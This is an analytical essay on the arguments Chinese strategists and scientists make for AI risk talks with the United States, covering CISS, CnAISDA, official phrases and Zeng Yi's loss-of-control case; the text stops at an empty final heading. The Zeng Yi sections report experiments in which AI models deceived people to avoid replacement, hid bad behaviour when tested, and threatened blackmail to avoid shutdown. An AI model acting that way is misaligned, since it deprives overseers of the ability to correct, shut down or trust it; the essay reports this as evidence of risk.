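# Arguments Chinese proponents make for AI risk dialogue with the United States

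## Who argues for talks and in what official language

China and the United States are the two leading AI powers, and their governments have met occasionally since 2023 to discuss AI's dangers. These include misuse by people, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to plan an attack, and dangers from the systems themselves. The gravest danger from the systems is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In China, a fairly small group of strategists, scientists and ethics scholars publicly argues that the two countries should discuss these dangers even while they compete over nearly everything else.

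These proponents of talks do not speak for the Chinese government, but several have held office in it or advise it now. Most of them write in set phrases from Party leaders' speeches. They often argue for talks with Washington by saying that an official phrase already requires such talks, so a reader who skips the phrases as padding will miss much of the argument.

### The people and where they work

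The strategists come from diplomacy and security studies and are based at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The best known of them is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. In 2019, according to the China Development Research Foundation's profile *Fu Ying*, she directed the centre and was vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Da Wei, a professor of international relations, now directs the centre. Xiao Qian, a deputy director, and Sun Chenghao, a research fellow, both write often about AI talks with the United States.

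Tsinghua set up CISS in November 2018, in part to offer policy suggestions to decision-makers, according to CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026). CISS says on its website that its work serves "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". Its staff list shows that a deputy secretary of the university's Party committee heads the centre's management committee.

Academicians have a different kind of standing. They are leading researchers elected for life by the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, both state bodies, and no honour in Chinese science ranks higher. The academies also advise the state, so an academician can expect officials to listen. The most prominent academician who warns about AI is Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xi Jinping, China's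 leader, has sent Yao a public letter of praise (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

The ethics scholars work on what rules AI should follow and who should write them. One of them, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Zeng has sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and on China's national committee for AI governance, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, and is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). The Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University lists the municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology as the institute's supervisor.

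Xue Lan came to the subject from public policy. The publisher KeAi's profile, *Lan Xue*, lists Xue as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. In 2021, an advisory body of the science ministry, then chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Xue also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which the university approved in April 2020. One of the institute's stated aims is to provide "intellectual support" for China's part in governing AI worldwide.

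Fewer people are behind the calls for talks than the number of institutes suggests, because some are affiliated with more than one. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS and vice dean of Xue's institute. Yao chairs the academic committee of that institute, and Xue is also on the CISS list. Calls for talks from two Tsinghua institutes in the same month are therefore weaker evidence of broad Chinese opinion than they may seem.

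### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Other countries followed. A year later the US Commerce Department brought nine countries and the European Union together in San Francisco as an international network. China was not included, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists guesses about why China was absent: the bureaucracy in Beijing may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

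Several groups in China were competing for the role. Beijing and Shanghai each gained an institute, and Zeng Yi presented a slide at the United Nations about a national network that did not yet officially exist. The eventual body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has eight members: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They include Zeng's employer but not Zeng's own institute, Beijing-AISI.

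CnAISDA differs from its British and American counterparts, which test models themselves. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, and they found no separate staff, research teams or budget. Some of its members test models under their own names. Fu Ying has written that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but it is unclear which department supported it. Geopolitechs, in *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, called CnAISDA "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body", possibly a sign that the government had not yet made up its mind.

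It has at least remained active. In July 2026 it organised an evening workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including American and British conference delegates, where Yao presented Tsinghua's latest work on testing models, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Its value to the proponents is mostly diplomatic, and it gives them no power over Chinese AI companies. Foreign safety institutes now have a Chinese point of contact, and the people they reach there are largely those who wanted such contacts in the first place.

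### Advice without a mandate

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. In official dialogue, or Track I, the two governments talk through officials who can make commitments on their behalf. Track II dialogue is for people without an official role, such as scholars, retired diplomats and retired officers. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) also describes a mixed form, Track 1.5, in which officials and outsiders take part together.

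Participants in Track II meetings cannot sign agreements for their governments, so they can try out proposals that a serving diplomat would first have to clear with several ministries. No government loses face if the other side rejects a proposal, and participants often report back to their governments afterwards. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run a Track II dialogue on AI since October 2019. It started more than four years before the two governments first met on the subject. Xu and Sun acknowledge as a weakness of the format that most participants are foreign-policy and military specialists, and few have first-hand knowledge of the technology.

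What a scholar like Xiao Qian says probably reflects the state's position more closely than the views of an American think tank scholar would, but less closely than a ministry press conference. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main route by which policy ideas reach China's leaders. They also note that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. Such expert opinions are not government policy but help to shape the debate inside China, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). It would be wrong to quote Xiao as "Beijing's position", but also wrong to treat Xiao as a dissenter, since someone who heads a university's international office and helps run a national security think tank is working well within permitted limits.

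It is harder to tell whether the advice changes anything. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists this remark first in a collection of such statements. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that warns of the dangers of superhuman AI.) Zeng and Yao had been using similar language for years. This order of events is consistent with their having influenced Xi, and Singer and colleagues cautiously favour an explanation of this kind because of an earlier speech by him. But Chinese leaders could have picked up the idea from foreign summits or from their own ministries. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, which it could want without being worried about AI.

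### The official phrases and where they come from

Proponents most often reach for "community with a shared future for mankind", which older translations give as "community of common destiny". It refers to a world whose countries depend on one another so closely that they share one fate. Official histories credit Xi with it. A State Council white paper of 2023, which "The World and Japan" Database (2023)

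 reproduces, dates the phrase to a speech in Moscow in 2013. The speech is Xi (2013), in *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Global Peace and Development*, and the line that China Daily (2025) quotes from it is about a community "in which everyone has in himself a little bit of others". Xi's predecessor got there first, however. Hu (2012), in *Full text of Hu's report at 18th Party Congress*, had asked four months earlier for more awareness of "human beings sharing a community of common destiny", and had added that a country should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others while it pursues its own interests. The Chinese term, *mingyun gongtongti*, is the same in both texts. Applied to AI, it implies that an accident in an American laboratory is China's business too, and the reverse.

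The phrase "responsible major country" is older still. Chinese diplomats were using it by the late 1990s, and Hu listed the role as a foreign policy aim in the same 2012 congress report. It draws on the idea of great-power responsibility, that the strongest states owe the world more because they can do more. The 2023 white paper applies the phrase to China's diplomacy over Korea, Iran and Afghanistan, according to the Party newspaper Global Times. When Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2023, he extended the duty to both countries. One of the five "pillars" he proposed for the relationship was "jointly shouldering responsibilities as major countries", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The wording also has an obvious appeal in Beijing because it ranks China beside the United States.

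The formula "development and security" holds that a country must pursue growth and security together, neither at the other's expense. Xi set it out in April 2014 at the first meeting of the Party's Central National Security Commission, arguing that development is the foundation of security and security the condition for development. The formula entered AI regulation in July 2023, when China's final rules on generative AI called for equal emphasis on both. The final rules were less strict than an earlier draft, a change that Singer and colleagues connect with the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Both a scholar who wants more safety testing and a ministry that wants less can therefore cite the formula.

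### One word for safety and security

The word translated as "security" in that formula, *anquan*, also means "safety". English speakers usually distinguish safety, the absence of accidents, from security, protection from enemies and political threats. Chinese uses the same word in "national security", "cybersecurity" and "AI safety". DigiChina considers the meaning clear enough in discussions of AI safety institutes, but notes that inside China the word keeps both senses.

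Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued in 2025 that Western observers see more agreement on AI safety than there is. Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued that year in the name of *anquan*. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions for their models, update the questions at least monthly and guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards.

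This is good evidence of what the regulator puts first, but weak evidence of what Yao or Zeng mean by the word. Colville, too, thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek talks on catastrophic risks. But if the two governments signed a promise to cooperate on AI *anquan*, Chinese officials could count policing political speech as part of the agreement, which would surprise American officials. Sun and Liu, both from CISS, proposed in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024) that the first official talks begin with an exchange of views on terminology, which is sensible given how differently the two sides could read *anquan*.

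### Why scholars keep to the phrases

Party supervision partly explains why proponents use official language. The way the system works also suggests a more practical reason, though proponents don't give it themselves. A scholar's memo has to pass through officials, who take a risk by forwarding a new idea. The risk is smaller if the idea is presented as an application of Xi's own words. For example, a scholar can quote "development and security" when warning that a serious accident would set China's AI industry back by years, but would be arguing against that phrase by calling for the industry to slow down for the sake of safety.

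CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but reverses the order in Chinese. Singer and colleagues read this as a way to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

People who use the official phrases can also speak plainly, at least if they have Yao's rank. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Still, with most proponents, an outsider cannot tell whether a given phrase expresses a conviction or is used to get a hearing, and it may often do both. It is more useful to ask whether a reason for talks remains once the phrase is removed.

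### Official contacts up to 2024

The governments had made a start of their own by then:

- 1–2 November 2023: China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or through problems of control.
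- 15 November 2023: Xi and Biden met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.
- January 2024: Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, met in Bangkok and settled on that spring for the first round.
- 14 May 2024: officials of the two countries held that round in Geneva.

The American and Chinese accounts of the San Francisco summit describe the AI talks differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only "government talks on AI", next to a working group on narcotics, and gave far more space to Xi's complaint that American export controls were meant to contain China.

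Both sides sent diplomats and technology officials to the Geneva talks. China's delegation came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office. The two sides compared their approaches to AI risk. Then, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated, China sternly protested American restrictions and called for the United Nations to lead. Geopolitechs described the result as very limited consensus and no agreement.

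No second round followed, and official discussion of AI risk stopped for two years, apart from one sentence on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden agreed on in November 2024. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to talk again, and Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that they held a first session in September.

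## Fu Ying's argument from shared catastrophe

Fu Ying has called for China and the United States to work together on AI since 2019. At first she was mainly concerned with how AI would change relations between states, but by 2026 she was urging cooperation against catastrophe. Her basic reasoning has changed much less. She argues that AI could do harm that no country can keep out alone, so the two leading AI countries have to deal with it together.

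### From world order to catastrophe

Fu's 2019 essay on AI and international relations appears to be the same as an English paper, CISS's *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), which deals with AI's effects on international norms and on the distribution of power among countries. The essay was not about machines escaping control. A Stanley Center paper on AI and nuclear weapons (2020) quotes a passage in which Fu limits the discussion to certain AI technologies.

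On 21 November 2019 Fu joined a panel at the New Economy Forum in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. CISS published her notes as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* ("Fu Ying's remarks on AI at the New Economy Forum"). She said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was still a long way off, but that AI had already overtaken people in some narrow fields and that the number of such fields was growing fast.

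By then Fu and John Allen, a retired US general, had started the CISS–Brookings dialogue. After three day-long meetings on military AI, they wrote *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* for Noema magazine (17 December 2020), urging both countries to develop common norms on AI even though relations were getting worse. The Star's *China-US relations* (2020) reported that, more broadly, Fu wanted the two countries to build a global system for governing AI together, and linked this aim to fears of a new kind of arms race. At this stage the argument was mainly about the danger of people using AI weapons against each other.

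At a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit on 10 February 2025, Fu also warned that machines could get the better of people. She spoke alongside Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who led the International AI Safety Report. The South China Morning Post published an edited English text two days later, according to CISS's introduction to the speech, *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰* (2025). In the English text, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu recalled telling Kissinger in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity. But if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

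A year later, at the Munich Security Conference of 13–15 February 2026, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CISS and Brookings had just held the 14th round of their dialogue in the same city. CISS (2026) reports that the more than 40 participants discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks and what to do about misuse by non-state groups.

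### The argument in steps

Fu writes as a diplomat and does not number her premises. Her fullest recent essay, which dates from September 2025 or later, is largely a discussion of a book on AI that Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Together with the Paris remarks, it supplies these steps:

1. The worst harms from AI would cross borders. If cooperation fails, writes Fu, in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, both countries will suffer and "humanity will pay the price".
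2. No country can shield itself alone. CGTN's *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way to keep AI power* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster, has her warning in Paris that AI could beat humankind if countries confront it separately.
3. Rivalry blocks the cooperation that would prevent these harms. In Paris Fu called geopolitical interference a "third level" of concern about AI safety, after the problems of today's applications and the risks of future systems.
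4. The two leading AI powers must therefore talk and work together.

Fu relies on other people's authority for the first step. She cites Kissinger and his co-authors on weapons, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the possibility that AI will come to influence or even control human beings. Her own writing offers little to persuade someone who doubts Hinton. The step is easier to accept for misuse, since a pathogen or computer virus made with AI's help would spread across borders.

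The second step needs qualification, because a government can do a good deal alone, such as testing its own companies' models and strengthening its own networks. But it cannot inspect a laboratory in another country or recall a model that people all over the world have downloaded. On this last point, Fu's argument conflicts with her own defence of open-source AI, which most Chinese developers favour. Bengio objected in Paris that bad actors could misuse openly released models. Fu answered that openness lets people find and fix weaknesses sooner, and that she worried more about the opaque models of some large companies. Bengio conceded that open models make problems easier to find. But a fix does not reach copies that a malicious user has already downloaded, so China's open models are one reason other countries cannot shield themselves.

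In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wrote that some Chinese developers had released models without public safety evaluations, and that this put the Chinese side at a disadvantage in the debates at Munich. If Fu is right that nobody can manage these risks alone, publishing such evaluations would be an obvious offer for China to make.

In the third step of her argument, Fu asked her Paris audience to picture the 2020s as a chart with two lines, one for technology that climbs ever more steeply and one for China–US relations that falls. The lines cross just when the world most needs cooperation. She thought the best route to safe AI would combine American strength in advanced models with China's strength in applying AI. She admitted that few people saw much promise in this, and Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*,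 reported that the prospect was bleak.

Fu blames "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress". An American official could agree that rivalry makes AI more dangerous and still reject her account of its cause. The step also claims too much if it means that rivals cannot cooperate, since Fu's own essay recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control and verification during the Cold War. That history supports her conclusion, because it suggests that talks need not wait for relations to improve. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise concludes that the United States and China can reduce AI risks together if their goals are modest.

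### What the shared-future phrase adds

The argument so far is that each country should talk out of self-interest, because it will suffer if it doesn't. The phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" also makes talking a duty. In the Chinese text of her November 2019 remarks, Fu says that China hopes for a future world that is an interdependent *mingyun gongtongti* (community with a shared future). In the same sentence she gives the matching policy of promoting wide international dialogue, taking part in cooperation and encouraging common rules, so that AI is safe, reliable and responsible. She then quotes Xi on creating and sharing the age of intelligent machines.

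Whether AI is dangerous enough to justify talks with a rival is a matter of judgement, and a cautious Chinese official may well say no. But Fu links the case for talks to China's settled doctrine of seeking a shared future, so an opponent has to explain why that doctrine does not apply to a danger that threatens everyone.

The state press has since carried the connection further than Fu did in 2019. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published the day the Munich conference opened, applies the shared-future phrase to superintelligence. According to the article, a country might build the first superintelligence without foreign help, but making it safe for all humanity would take global collaboration. This is a sharper version of Fu's second step, since it grants that a country can create the danger alone and denies only that the country can manage it without others.

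The shared-future phrase does not by itself give a reason for talking to Washington in particular. It covers all of humanity, and a Chinese official could satisfy it by going to the United Nations, so Fu has to add that China and the United States are the two leading countries in AI. The phrase also does not show how urgent AI is. Fu wrote in April 2025 that no country could deal with fentanyl alone and that the problem called for joint effort, "not economic coercion". In September 2025 she applied the shared-future phrase to China's relations with its Asian neighbours. An official who accepts all this still needs evidence about AI to decide whether it should come before the other problems.

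Fu can also make her case without the phrase. It appears neither in the newspaper text of her Paris remarks nor in the longer account, *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (2025), which the website China-US Focus published on 17 February. The longer account does include other diplomatic formulas, such as "mutual respect" and "win-win cooperation", but the warning about the machines does not depend on them, and an American can accept it without accepting any Chinese doctrine.

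### Why a common danger may not produce restraint

A government can believe everything Fu says about the danger and still want the other side to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. The New York Times' *The one danger that should unite the US and China* argues forcefully for cooperation but acknowledges that neither country will be eager to accept limits that slow its AI industry, because the rewards of reaching superintelligence first look so large.

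Two countries that face a shared catastrophe can each have a reason to want an agreement to slow AI development and a reason to cheat on it. Suppose that each country would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and that each country that slows down makes the catastrophe 2 percentage points less likely. A country that slows down also loses 3 units in growth and military advantage. If it slows down alone, it gives up 3 units to avoid an expected loss of 2, so it has no reason to do so. If both slow down, each gives up 3 units and avoids an expected loss of 4, a net gain of 1. But if only one slows down, the other gains 2 units because it gives up nothing.

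The result depends on how much each country gives up by slowing down. If each gave up only 1 unit, it would slow down without any talks, and if each gave up 5, even an agreement that both sides kept would leave them worse off. The two governments must also roughly agree on how great the danger is. If one of them thinks AI is half as dangerous as the other does, it expects to avoid only 2 units of loss under the agreement and will refuse to give up 3. Fu's premises establish that both countries are exposed to the danger, but not that both governments think it great enough to justify slowing down.

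In mid-2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement. He described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, both restrained only by money and physical limits (Ferguson 2026). The two governments have since held a first session of talks, but they remain far from mutual restraint.

In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Thomas Greminger replies that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. He thinks this shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. The argument is convincing for modest measures such as warning each other of an accident, where cheating gains a country almost nothing, but less so for a limit on how powerful a model may be.

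Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become unless they adopt shared guardrails. If so, a country that slows down gives up less than it thinks, because a lead would have made it less secure than it expected. This weakens the objection, but it will not persuade a government that expects a decisive lead.

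An agreement that requires concessions also has to let each side check on the other. Fu reports that Kissinger and his co-authors worry about this because weapons leave traces when a country builds and deploys them, while an AI program can run on any networked computer. The shared-future phrase doesn't limit any model, set a deadline for reporting accidents or grant a right of inspection, so a government could endorse it without changing what it does.

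According to Jiang's account of Munich, nobody has settled who should lead the response to an AI crisis, whom a government or company should notify, how soon, or what it should disclose. A defender of Fu could say that the phrase is only meant to get officials to start talks, where they can work out such terms. That use is reasonable as long as nobody treats accepting the phrase as agreeing to the terms.

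### The charge that the language serves Chinese influence

Some critics see this kind of language as a bid for influence. Semafor's *China enjoys the silence at Munich Security Conference* (2026) described Beijing's claim to be a reliable global partner as a well-worn narrative "aimed at garnering influence amid US chaos". The article was describing China's overall message at the conference, of which Fu's remarks on AI were a small part.

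Fu's own reflections on Munich give the critics some support. China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* summarises them without mentioning AI risk. In that summary, Fu sees the turmoil in the international order as an opportunity for China to play a more constructive role, including by strengthening solidarity among developing countries and stabilising relations between major powers. Her essay on the Kissinger book similarly mixes the two aims, urging China to "articulate China's own ideas and positions" and contribute solutions as ways of building a shared future.

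Institutions matter more than one diplomat's phrasing. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China launched WAICO, an international AI organisation headquartered there. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counted 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. A "community" that China hosts and the United States has not joined looks more like a coalition than the partnership Fu describes.

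The same Asia Society report judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support from Chinese regulators, who still put political content first. Xi's call that July for measures against loss of control suggests more interest at the top, but not necessarily a change in regulators' priorities. Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Party's aim of using AI to build national strength tightly constrains individual companies and scientists. Sincere Chinese experts may therefore be unable to deliver what they call for.

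None of this refutes Fu's argument, since a government may want influence and also be right that AI accidents cross borders. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, a Brookings discussion with Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan expected Xi to want a leading part in global AI governance, and to see the May 2026 summit with President Donald Trump as a chance to show the world that the two countries were working together. If Xi wants credit for cooperation, he has some reason to make it succeed, and American negotiators can ask for something specific in return. They might start with joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which the Asia Society report rates as more promising than proposals about loss of control.

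## Zeng Yi's argument from loss of control

Zeng Yi, the AI researcher and ethics scholar who heads Beijing-AISI, makes his own argument that AI could escape human control, whereas Fu Ying relies on other people's authority for the claim. He argues that nobody knows how to prevent a disaster and that this is reason enough to hold off on superintelligence, though he does not predict that a disaster will happen. He made the case to the UN Security Council in July 2023 and again at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026.

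### The Security Council briefing

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. It heard two outside experts, Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. In what he called a personal view, Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction", according to the official record, the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

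Zeng argued that AI can already exploit human weaknesses, that people have found no protection against this, and that a system doing so would not know what death means. He also argued that nobody has given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one may take decades. He suggested that the Council set up an expert working group on both problems.

The wording is slightly different in Zeng's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the version that Global Times published the next day, where the risk of extinction "will be present". Neither version gives a probability. According to Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("Zeng Yi: the risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed"), Zeng, by then also a professor at Renmin University, said much the same at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026.

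China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned at the same Council meeting of misuse by terrorists and, as MIRI records, wanted people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng expressed similar concerns in stronger language.

### The meeting on Capitol Hill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, chaired the 2026 meeting, a public discussion that lasted about 75 minutes. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, joined him in person. Zeng and Xue Lan joined by video from China.

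The correct date for the Capitol Hill discussion is 29 April, and the time difference explains most of the confusion. The discussion took place on the evening of Wednesday 29 April in Washington, when it was 7 a.m. on Thursday 30 April in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, uses the Chinese date.

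Sanders asked whether people like Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, were exaggerating. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng answered by citing the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025 that he said he, Xue and Tegmark all supported. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Zeng said scientists had neither the evidence nor "a practical way" to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

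He described two ways in which people could lose control. They might hand decisions to AI, or fail to notice when and how they should step in. With early chatbots, a person still decided what to do with the output. Newer systems work so fast, and their behaviour is so hard to interpret, that people may not spot a danger in time.

### From a missing method to talks

Zeng gave a fuller version in an interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, on 9 January 2026. His argument, pieced together from his statements, is that nobody has evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe or a workable method for keeping it safe, and that the harm cannot be undone if it goes wrong. A race leaves less time to find a method, so on this argument the countries in the race should talk before any of them builds superintelligence.

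Zeng told People's Daily that today's main technique for controlling AI will probably fail. Developers have people rate a model's answers and then train the model on the ratings. Zeng expects superintelligence to have many thoughts that people can't understand, and it is hard to see how anyone could rate those. He also cited research in which models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid bad behaviour when they recognised a test. Hiding bad behaviour during tests is a particular problem because developers would rely on tests for evidence of safety.

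The panel on Capitol Hill disagreed about why models behave like this. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI system, facing a shutdown, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. He argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve the goal. Zeng thought the system had learned from people. "AI is a mirror", he said, and every one of the 94 classes of threat in his institute's safety benchmark has a counterpart in human behaviour. That is weak evidence, because researchers naturally sort threats into kinds they already know. The cause matters because better training data might help if models copy bad human behaviour, whereas on Tegmark's explanation the problem could appear even if the data contained none.

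The People's Daily interviewer, Peng Fei, asked why societies could not learn to manage superintelligence, as they eventually had with every other major technology. Zeng replied that superintelligence might think for itself, which no earlier tool could do, and that its abilities could turn a tiny error in its goals into a catastrophe. People made cars and aircraft safer by learning from crashes, but they could not learn from an accident that nobody survived.

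Zeng said in 2023 that a solution might take decades, while Krueger guessed at the Sanders meeting that companies might reach superintelligence in about five years. If both are even roughly right, companies will build superintelligence long before anyone has a solution. But in People's Daily, Zeng advised only that we "slow down a bit", in China Daily's translation, which would not provide the decades he said a solution might need. The ban in the open letter fits his premises much better. Perhaps he chose milder words because he was writing for Party readers about an industry that the Party wants to grow.

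Zeng also argues for more than talks between Beijing and Washington. In 2023 he wanted the United Nations to take the central role, and in January 2026 he called for an effective international body to coordinate AI governance. The China Daily article that applied the shared-future phrase to superintelligence consisted of excerpts from this interview, so Zeng was the one who extended Fu's argument in this way. At the Sanders meeting, Xue did most of the arguing for the two countries to work together.

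### An argument from ignorance

Tegmark told Sanders that the risk of unregulated AI ending civilisation was probably well above 20 per cent. Krueger put the risk above 50 per cent if nobody acted. Zeng agreed that the danger was real but gave no figure. He openly disagreed with Krueger about where things were heading, saying that superintelligence could be "super evil" but could also be "super altruistic".

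Krueger is making a prediction, which a listener who thinks disaster unlikely will reject. The same listener can accept Zeng's argument, because it depends only on the claim that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe. Similarly, a drug regulator can refuse to approve a new medicine without showing that it kills people, because the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Tegmark made a similar comparison at the meeting, complaining that American law holds a sandwich shop to stricter safety standards than an AI company.

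This reasoning could be used against any new technology. Nobody can prove in advance that one is harmless, so a government that always demanded such proof would never allow anything. Zeng therefore needs a reason to treat superintelligence differently. The experiments on deception are part of that reason, and the lack of a second chance is the rest. I think together they justify asking for evidence of safety before anyone builds it, although we can learn little from them about how likely a disaster is.

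It is harder to say how much evidence of safety would be enough. Zeng told Sanders that a mathematical guarantee of complete AI safety may be impossible, and cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. These results rule out a universal safety test for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program, so they support Zeng's point only loosely. He asks for the highest safety that people can achieve rather than perfection. Two governments could accept that standard and still disagree about whether a given system met it. Chinese and Western scientists have jointly proposed red lines in an attempt to be more definite.

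### Xue Lan on fragmented efforts

Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear weapons and pandemics. Xue listed the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, and regional and bilateral initiatives, and called them all "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, rule-making that lags behind the technology, and rivalry between the major AI countries.

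Zeng treats uncertainty about the risk as the reason to act. Xue observes that governments tend not to act on risks they cannot see clearly, which is a problem for Zeng. Both can be right, since Zeng is saying what governments should do and Xue is describing what they actually do.

The two men also differ on how to regulate. Xue described a Chinese approach in which officials write rules quickly, fix the gaps later, work with companies and avoid heavy punishment unless the public is in clear danger. That approach is sensible when mistakes can be corrected, but Zeng's worry about superintelligence is that they can't be.

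Xue proposed "safe zones" where China and the United States could cooperate despite their rivalry, starting with safety standards, technology and protocols. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), the text of his answers that his institute published, specifies "protocols for emergencies". In the institute's news report, he also proposes shared systems for monitoring risks, which do not appear in Pekingnology's transcript. These additions are more useful than what he said on the night because officials could negotiate over them.

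### How commentators received the meeting

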